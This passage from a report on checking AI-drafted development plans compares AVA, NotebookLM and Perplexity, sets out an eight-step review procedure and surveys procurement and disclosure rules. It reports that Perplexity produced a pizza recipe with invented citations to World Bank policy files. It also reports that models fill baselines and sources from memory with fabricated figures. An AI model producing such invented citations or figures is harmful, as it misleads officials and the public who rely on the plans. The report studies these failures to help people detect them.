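The researchers compared AVA with two commercial tools, Google's NotebookLM and Perplexity, on 92 questions. They gave each tool the same 300 World Bank documents and turned off Perplexity's web search. Some questions had nothing to do with the documents, such as a request for a pizza recipe from the policy files. AVA declined 11 questions, including all the irrelevant ones, while NotebookLM declined about 3 and Perplexity declined none. Perplexity produced a pizza recipe with invented citations to World Bank policy documents for ingredients such as yeast and flour.

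The pizza question shows that limiting a tool to a trusted library does not stop fabrication unless the tool can also decline to answer. But it is much easier to recognise that a question about a recipe is out of place than to notice that a report gives a country's vaccination rate for 2019 but not for 2021. Framework drafters need a tool that declines to give the 2021 rate when the library doesn't contain it.

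Two language models also graded the answers. One gave AVA an average of 8.35 out of 10, against 7.77 for Perplexity and 7.71 for NotebookLM. The other gave all three tools averages within about a tenth of a point of each other. These scores are weak evidence about fabrication, because none of the eight criteria, which included relevance, coherence and grammar, measured whether the cited page supported each claim.

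### The field study of AVA

The field study ran for five months, from a first survey in April 2025 to the end of August, and included more than 2,200 people in 116 countries. About 95 per cent worked outside the World Bank, for example in universities, charities and governments. Karnatak and colleagues also interviewed 20 users. In the best-known result, sustained use was associated with savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, by users' own estimates. The paper's summary gives this range, but its results table gives 1.8 to 3.3 hours.

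That result compares people who returned to AVA with people who used it in only one session. Before and after the trial, both groups estimated how much time AI tools of any kind had saved them in the previous week. Respondents chose a range, such as 4 to 6 hours, so the researchers calculated a lower and an upper figure. The averages below follow from the paper's regression results.

| Group | Hours saved, before | Hours saved, after | Change |
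|---|---|---|---|
| Used AVA in one session | 4.9 to 9.0 | 2.2 to 4.2 | −2.8 to −4.8 |
| Returned to AVA | 5.5 to 9.7 | 4.6 to 8.1 | −0.9 to −1.5 |

Returning users reported smaller savings after the trial than before it. The apparent benefit of 1.8 to 3.3 hours arises because the estimates of one-session users fell further. The difference was also not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. People who already found AI useful may have been more likely to come back, so the comparison does not show that AVA saved anyone time.

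The study also included a randomised comparison, which is better suited to that question. The researchers gave 80 per cent of registrants access and put the rest on a waiting list. Those with access reported saving slightly less time than those without, by 0.6 hours on the lower figure and 0.8 on the upper, but neither difference was statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence against AVA, because only 11 per cent of those with access completed the final survey, compared with 22 per cent of those on the waiting list. Many people on the waiting list also used ChatGPT or similar tools, so the trial partly compared AVA with those tools. The final survey began only 12 days after the library grew, which gave users little time to get used to the larger version.

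None of these estimates measures accuracy. A tool could save a drafter several hours by supplying wrong baselines quickly.

### How users treated citations and refusals

Of the 20 AVA users interviewed, 17 rated its citation feature five out of five for usefulness and the other three rated it four. Most checked citations selectively, typically when a claim surprised them or contained a number. None reported a mismatch between a claim and its source.

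This is encouraging because the numbers in a results table need checking. But we don't know from the interviews how many citations people opened, and a person who checks only what looks surprising will miss a plausible misreading in the text. In the final survey, 82 per cent of 118 users agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy. Responses to a survey of 100 people inside the tool were less favourable, with 65 per cent finding the citations relevant. Such opinions can't replace a count of errors, because users can misjudge accuracy, as did the doctors who considered faulty AI drafts safe. Karnatak and colleagues warn that people may stop checking a tool that is usually right.

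Most interviewees also accepted AVA's refusals to answer. A researcher in Malaysia described "I don't know" as half of the answer, and some users took a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research. Others found refusals rude or unhelpful. A strategy officer at an international organisation threatened to go back to Google if AVA kept refusing, and a start-up founder in Ghana turned to Perplexity for questions AVA could not answer.

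A tool's refusal to answer protects a document only if the drafter accepts the refusal. A drafter who must fill in a baseline cell may take the same question to a tool that always answers, and the finished table will not show where the figure came from. One policy analyst rephrased questions until AVA gave a result. Rephrasing can fix a badly worded question, but it also gives a weak answer more chances to pass the checker.

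### ImpactAI and calculated figures

The World Bank's ImpactAI, now open to outside users, covers a narrower field. It uses a database of randomised controlled trials, which compare people who receive a programme with similar people who do not. Wang's poster *ImpactAI*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a team asking for evidence on cash transfers and women's empowerment in South Asia. The software identifies the programme, outcome and region in the question and retrieves matching studies. It then converts their results to a common scale and calculates an average effect. A language model writes the answer from the retrieved studies, and the software adds links to them.

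The average is a legitimate calculation, but it may not appear in any of the linked studies. A reviewer who opened every link would find the inputs but would still have to repeat the calculation to check the result. Wang says the team evaluates retrieval, accuracy and the standardisation of results, but gives no scores.

### One indicator in three tools

Suppose a provincial health office wants to track how many maternal deaths a hospital committee reviews within 30 days, and nobody has yet measured this in the province. The table shows what each of the three main types of tool would probably do, judging by its design.

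| | Mongolia's assistant | StatGPT | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Proposes it, with a unit | Finds it only if a database has such a series | Finds similar indicators in Bank reports |
| Baseline | May suggest a value | Has none to copy | May find one for another place or year |
| Likeliest error | An invented baseline | An exact figure for a related indicator, such as maternal mortality | A real figure applied to the wrong province or year |
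| Correct response | Leave the baseline empty | Report that no data are available | Decline to give a baseline |

Mongolia's assistant is the only one of the three that writes the whole row, which makes it the most useful for drafting but also the most at risk of fabricating content. StatGPT and AVA are safer sources for a figure, but neither is designed to decide what a province should measure. An office could combine them by using the assistant to propose the indicator and filling in the baseline only from a database query or a cited page. For this indicator, the baseline would stay empty until the province had counted its reviews.

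## How to check a draft framework before it is published

Even an office that takes its figures only from database queries and cited pages has to check the finished table, because someone may have copied a number into the wrong row or typed one from memory. Nobody appears to have tested the eight-step procedure below as a whole on a development framework. Researchers have measured the benefit of a few steps, mostly on academic references, and the rest are based on reasoning.

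The example is the made-up line from the maternal health table, "3.1.3 Proportion of maternal deaths reviewed by a facility committee within 30 days". It has a world baseline of 41.6 per cent for 2015, a level of 90 per cent for 2030, and a 2016 WHO and UNFPA survey as its source. The genuine lines for 3.1.1 and 3.1.2 need the same checks, because a real indicator can have a wrong baseline.

### Step 1: Fix the official list and its version

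The reviewer saves a copy of the official list and notes its version. The SDG list has no version number, but the header of the United Nations file lists, by number, the documents that created and amended it. In the edition issued after the 2025 review, the last number is E/CN.3/2025/6. The refinements of March 2026 come from E/CN.3/2026/12, so a header without that number belongs to an old file. The United Nations web page for the list is unreliable for checking the version, because one paragraph includes the 2026 refinements and another stops at 2025.

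For a national or district plan, the reviewer needs the version that the government or council adopted, with the date of the decision. If a draft mixes frameworks, the reviewer needs a separate list for each.

The case for this step rests mainly on reasoning, but a test by Shah and colleagues gives it some support. Models in that test caught far fewer outdated citations when the record of amendments was incomplete.

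### Step 2: Look up every code and its exact wording

The code 3.1.3 is not in the official list, so a reviewer can reject it within seconds. The reviewer then compares the wording of the genuine items, including every number, with the official text. Even a single missing word, such as "global" in target 3.1, matters.

Identical wording under two codes may be correct. Some SDG indicators appear under more than one target, and 13.2.1 reappears as 13.b.1 with a slight amendment. Deleting one of them as a duplicate removes a real entry.

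No study has measured how many invented indicators this step catches, but the reasoning for it is strong because a complete list shows definitively whether each code exists.

### Step 3: Compare each baseline with the official database

The reviewer checks each figure's value, unit, year and place. The UN database has no series for 3.1.3, so the 41.6 per cent cannot have come from it. The baseline of 228 for 3.1.1 passes because it matches the UN annex. In a national plan, the same 228 would fail the check on place, even though it is an exact official figure.

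The reviewer should record the period the data cover as well as the year in the table, because the two can differ. *3.1.1*, a page on the SDG website of the Government of Tamil Nadu, India, gives a maternal mortality ratio of 54 for 2022, but its source column shows that the data cover 2018 to 2020. The page gives 58 for every year from 2018 to 2021, all from the 2017 to 2019 data. A plan with "baseline: 54 (2022)" would match this official page, although none of the data are from after 2020.

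National and international figures can also differ without either being invented. According to the WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the international estimates add 10 per cent to maternal deaths reported by sources other than civil registration and specialised studies, to allow for missed deaths early in pregnancy. The estimates for 2020 to 2022 also include a separate calculation of deaths due to COVID-19. If a plan uses 2021 as its baseline year, some of the later improvement may be due to the end of the pandemic. A statistician should decide whether that year is suitable.

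If the database has no figure, the reviewer notes the date of the search. Two indicators had no data in October 2025, but the United Nations expected data for both by December.

No one has directly measured how much this step helps. The IMF and UNICEF counted the wrong figures in models' answers in their tests, but did not measure how many a reviewer would remove by consulting the database.

### Step 4: Confirm that each source exists

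The "Global Survey of Maternal Death Review Practice" is made up, so a search of the WHO's and UNFPA's publications would not find it. The search would probably find *Beyond the Numbers*, a real WHO guide to reviewing maternal deaths, published in 2004. A hurried drafter might put this book in the source column instead. The row would then cite a real publication on the right subject, but one published too early to contain a measurement from 2015.

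When a search doesn't find a cited source, the reviewer should write "not found" and ask the agency named as the publisher whether the source exists. The source may still be real, because old ministry reports often disappear from the web and automatic checkers raise many false alarms.

This step has been measured better than the others, but only for links and academic references, not for government reports. Rao and colleagues' link checker nearly eliminated broken links in the output of three newer models. *Nature*'s news team confirmed problems in most of the publications that a checker had ranked as most suspicious.

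### Step 5: Read the passage said to support the claim

The reviewer can't look up a passage in the invented survey because the survey doesn't exist. For indicator 3.1.1, the reviewer opens the WHO-led report and looks for 228 in the world row, under 2015.

Reading the surrounding text can also expose mistakes in the source. The WHO metadata gives a global maternal mortality ratio of 197 for 2023, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 174 and 234. It correctly gives a 50 per cent chance that the true value is below 197, but a few lines later it gives that chance as 10 per cent. The later line should have 174 instead of 197. A drafter who copied only that line would repeat the error, even if the citation was accurate.

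Researchers have measured how often citations misrepresent their sources, but not how much this remedy improves a framework. A list of error patterns helped the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, so reviewers should probably have one too.

### Step 6: Check that the document is still in force

A source may be real and accurately quoted but out of date. *Maternal mortality ratio*, a page from Bosnia and Herzegovina's statistics agency (BHAS), cites the 2023 edition of the international estimates, which the 2025 edition has replaced. The WHO issues new estimates every two to three years, so a plan that runs to 2030 will probably outlast the edition it cites.

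Definitions also change. NSO Malta's *Proportion of births attended by skilled health personnel* dates the latest metadata for indicator 3.1.2 to 27 March 2026, so a definition copied in 2025 needs to be checked against that version.

Asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for looking up the current edition. The OECD describes a study by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. This shows that missing a withdrawal is a common error when nobody supplies a record of withdrawals. The benefit of having a person look up the edition is inferred rather than tested.

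### Step 7: Label new items as proposals

Reviewing maternal deaths promptly may be a good idea, so the ministry can keep the indicator. It should remove the code "3.1.3", which makes the item look like part of the SDG list. It should also write "Proposed" in the same cell as the name, because a footnote is more likely to be lost when another office copies the table. The ministry can also propose the 90 per cent level, but without a baseline it cannot tell whether that would be ambitious.

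No test has measured whether such labels survive copying or prevent misunderstandings.

### Step 8: Record who checked what

Each row needs the reviewer's name, the date, the version of the list, and a result for each check. "Not found" and "not checked" must be separate entries, as they were in İlter's corrected study. The record for the example might read: "Code absent from the March 2026 list. No series in the UN database. Survey not found; WHO and UNFPA have no record of it."

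The benefit of keeping records is also inferred. In Tromsø, blank entries in a record would have shown before the consultation that the reference check was unfinished.

After all eight steps, the row looks like this:

| Cell | Draft | Checked version |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.1.3 | None |
| Indicator | Proportion of maternal deaths reviewed by a facility committee within 30 days | Proposed: same wording |
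| Baseline | 41.6% (world, 2015) | Not yet measured |
| Level for 2030 | 90% | 90% (proposed) |
| Source | WHO and UNFPA, 2016 | None |

### Why spot checks fail

Busy offices may prefer to check a random sample of rows. Suppose 10 of the 200 rows in a plan are fabricated and a reviewer checks 20. The sample misses all ten if every one of them is among the 180 unchecked rows. The chance of this is 180/200 for the first fabricated row, 179/199 for the next, and so on:

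chance of missing all ten = (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 34%

Larger samples are much better at showing that a problem exists, but they still leave many fabricated rows unchecked.

| Rows checked | Chance of missing all ten | Average number of fabricated rows left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 9 |
| 50 | 5% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fabricated row in the sample. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers found 41 per cent of planted errors. At that rate, a reviewer checking a sample of 20 rows would find no fabricated ones about 66 per cent of the time. If the plan contained only one fabricated row, even a perfect reviewer would miss it nine times out of ten, because it would not be in the sample.

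Checking a sample of rows is still useful for rejecting a bad draft quickly, since one invented row is reason enough to check the rest. A second reviewer can also use a sample to test the first reviewer's work, by repeating the checks on 20 rows after the first has finished all 200.

### Which checks to run on every row

Most of the checks need patience more than expertise, and several need doing only once per document, however many rows cite it.

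| Check | How often | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, wording and numbers match the official list | Every row | A program, or anyone with the list |
| Baseline has the right value, unit, year and place | Every row with a baseline | A program for database figures, staff for reports |
| Source exists and is the current edition | Once per document | Staff, with a librarian for hard cases |
| Cited passage contains the figure | Every row with a source | Anyone who can read the document |
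| Baseline fits the indicator's definition | Rows with old, adjusted or unusual data | A statistician |
| Research supports a claim about cause and effect | Rows with such claims | A subject specialist |

Software can do much of the checking of SDG baselines because the United Nations publishes its global SDG dataset in a form that programs can query.

The UN's classification of indicators can help an office decide which indicators its statistician should check first. In November 2025, 165 of the 234 indicators were in tier I, meaning they have an agreed method and enough countries regularly produce the data. Another 61 were in tier II, meaning they have an agreed method but many countries don't regularly produce the data. The other eight had parts in different tiers. A precise baseline for a tier II indicator in a country with few surveys is worth checking early.

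The check should cover the final text, after the last edit. According to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan contained false references that its lead authors thought were added inside government after they submitted their draft. If so, checking the submitted draft would not have caught them.

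### What institutions require

Official guidance generally makes a person responsible for checking AI output but often doesn't specify how. The *AI transparency statement* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency encourages staff not to rely on AI content without external verification. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) requires a person to check AI-generated information for accuracy before it is used and to note that AI produced it. A reviewer could satisfy either rule by reading a table and finding it plausible.

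PwC found that the managers' review in Tromsø was too general to reveal errors. It recommended a quality control system for documents that go to public consultation or a political decision, with a "real" review of both text and references. It also advised the municipality to define what checking AI content involves, including facts and sources, and to name who is responsible. Its other recommendations were to label AI-generated content and bar staff from using private accounts on free AI services.

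*Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (May 2025) is joint guidance from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group and the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects. It reports that models did well at classifying and summarising texts, but had trouble with completeness and relevance when extracting information. Filling a baseline cell from a report is an extraction task.

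Under the guidance, the required accuracy depends on the stakes. For the first search in a literature review, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group considered that a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 could be enough. If 100 relevant studies existed, the model would find 75 of them and add 50 irrelevant ones, which is tolerable when people will read the results. The group requires higher values for judging whether projects have met their key targets, and it checks generated summaries for faithfulness, meaning consistency with the source. *Quality first*, the group's later AI strategy, adds that evaluators who use AI must still compare several sources.

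Contracts can extend such duties to consultants. Australia's model clauses of March 2025 require a supplier to get the buyer's approval to use AI, check the accuracy of its output and keep detailed records, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a note from the government's legal service, AGS. A buyer could also require a consultant to deliver the record from step 8.

These documents set rules for AI output in general, and the World Bank and IFAD note also reports tests on evaluation tasks. None of the documents measures how often the rules prevent invented targets or indicators.

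### What disclosure can and cannot do

Newfoundland and Labrador has gone further than most Canadian provinces in requiring suppliers to disclose their use of AI. It changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the press exposed the false references in Deloitte's health workforce plan, and its tender forms on 15 January 2026. Suppliers must declare all intended uses of AI in the work. The province may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, and it can make a supplier restrict or switch off AI functions. The minister responsible, Barry Petten, says the government may approve, deny or audit a supplier's use of AI.

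Unless a supplier discloses that it is using AI, the buyer cannot ask sensible questions about the tool. Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte had no provisions on AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The province's general policy, which covers consultants, already required validation a month before the plan came out. Deloitte may have finished the work by then, so the dates do not prove a breach, but the policy did not lead anyone to find the false references before publication.

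Disclosing that AI was used to write a document does not show whether its contents are true. The UK Government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023, updated February 2025) includes sample questions for companies bidding for contracts. Bidders who used AI tick "yes" or "no" to say whether they have checked their answers for accuracy. Under the guidance, buyers should not score these responses. A tick does not show who checked the answers or what they looked up.

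Even a careful statement about AI use may not say what was checked. *Navigating AI & Digitalization in M&E* (Glandon, 2026), a working draft on monitoring and evaluation, discloses that Claude was used for "language refinement and editorial clarity" and accepts responsibility for any errors. This is more informative than a ticked box, but it doesn't say whether anyone checked the references afterwards. ENISA also reported using AI only for minor editing, but it published reports with broken links.

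There is no good evidence that an AI label makes readers more careful, and Wiles and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment with managers. If nearly all consultants use AI, a label also won't help a buyer choose which report to examine. Tom Cooper, a business professor quoted by The Canadian Press, thinks governments should already assume that consulting firms use it.

Australia's Department of Finance has a more useful test, which requires staff to disclose AI use when no subject expert has checked the content or when the content significantly influences policy decisions, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. They need not disclose routine drafting that staff have reviewed and approved. The test draws attention to unchecked text, but an official who skims a results table and approves it may well consider the table routine drafting.

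Disclosure also costs money if it includes detailed records. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, warns that suppliers may pass the cost of record-keeping on to the government. Paying someone to look up the baselines might give more protection than spending the same money on logging every use of a chatbot.

### Whether to ban AI from drafting

If everyone obeyed it, a ban on AI use would prevent more fabrication than disclosure would, because a model cannot invent a baseline in a document written without it. *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), a set of slides from the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, includes a clause that forbids a supplier from using AI without the customer's written consent. Refusing consent may be sensible for a short document with legal effect.

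A general ban would also stop harmless uses, such as suggesting indicators for a ministry to consider. PwC still recommends AI for first drafts in Tromsø, despite the problems there. A ban would be hard to enforce, too. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* points out that search engines and office software now include generative AI, often without users being told. Staff under pressure might also use private accounts, which would hide their AI use from reviewers.

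An office could keep most of the benefit with a narrower ban, which would let models propose indicators and edit explanations but forbid them to supply baselines, codes or sources from memory. Those cells could be filled only from a database query or a passage that a person has opened, and would otherwise stay blank. No trial has compared this rule with a complete ban, but the narrower ban targets the cells where an invented entry would pass for an established fact.

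Contracts can also set requirements for the report itself rather than for the use of AI. Another clause suggested by HWL Ebsworth requires reports to be free of fabricated sources. According to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, Australia plans standard terms that keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. Such terms give suppliers a reason to check their work and buyers a claim for compensation, but someone still has to find the fabrication.

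### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Checking every row will sometimes take as long as writing the table, which is the strongest practical objection to these checks. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group accepts that not every task benefits from language models once their costs are counted.

The time a check takes depends on how many rows the plan has, how many documents it cites and how long each takes to check. Suppose a plan has 200 rows that cite 40 documents. For each row, a reviewer spends one minute on the wording, five on the baseline, five on the cited passage and one on the record. The reviewer also spends five minutes per document finding it and checking its edition. With these made-up times, the whole check takes about 43 hours.

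If drafting with a model takes five hours, the total is 48 hours. An office that would need 80 hours to write the table by hand still saves 32 hours, but an office that would need only 45 loses three. The comparison slightly favours writing by hand because it assumes that a handwritten table needs no separate check.

A person who writes a baseline by hand normally finds and reads the source while drafting. When a model fills in the baseline from memory, the reviewer has to do this work later, which takes up much of the time saved in drafting. An office that counts only drafting time will therefore overestimate how much time it has saved.

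The easiest way to shorten the check is to give the reviewer fewer unsupported entries. If the model in the example left 80 baselines blank, the check would take 30 hours instead of 43, although staff would then have to search for any of those figures that exist. Recording the database query or page number beside each figure would save more time, because the reviewer could go straight to the source.
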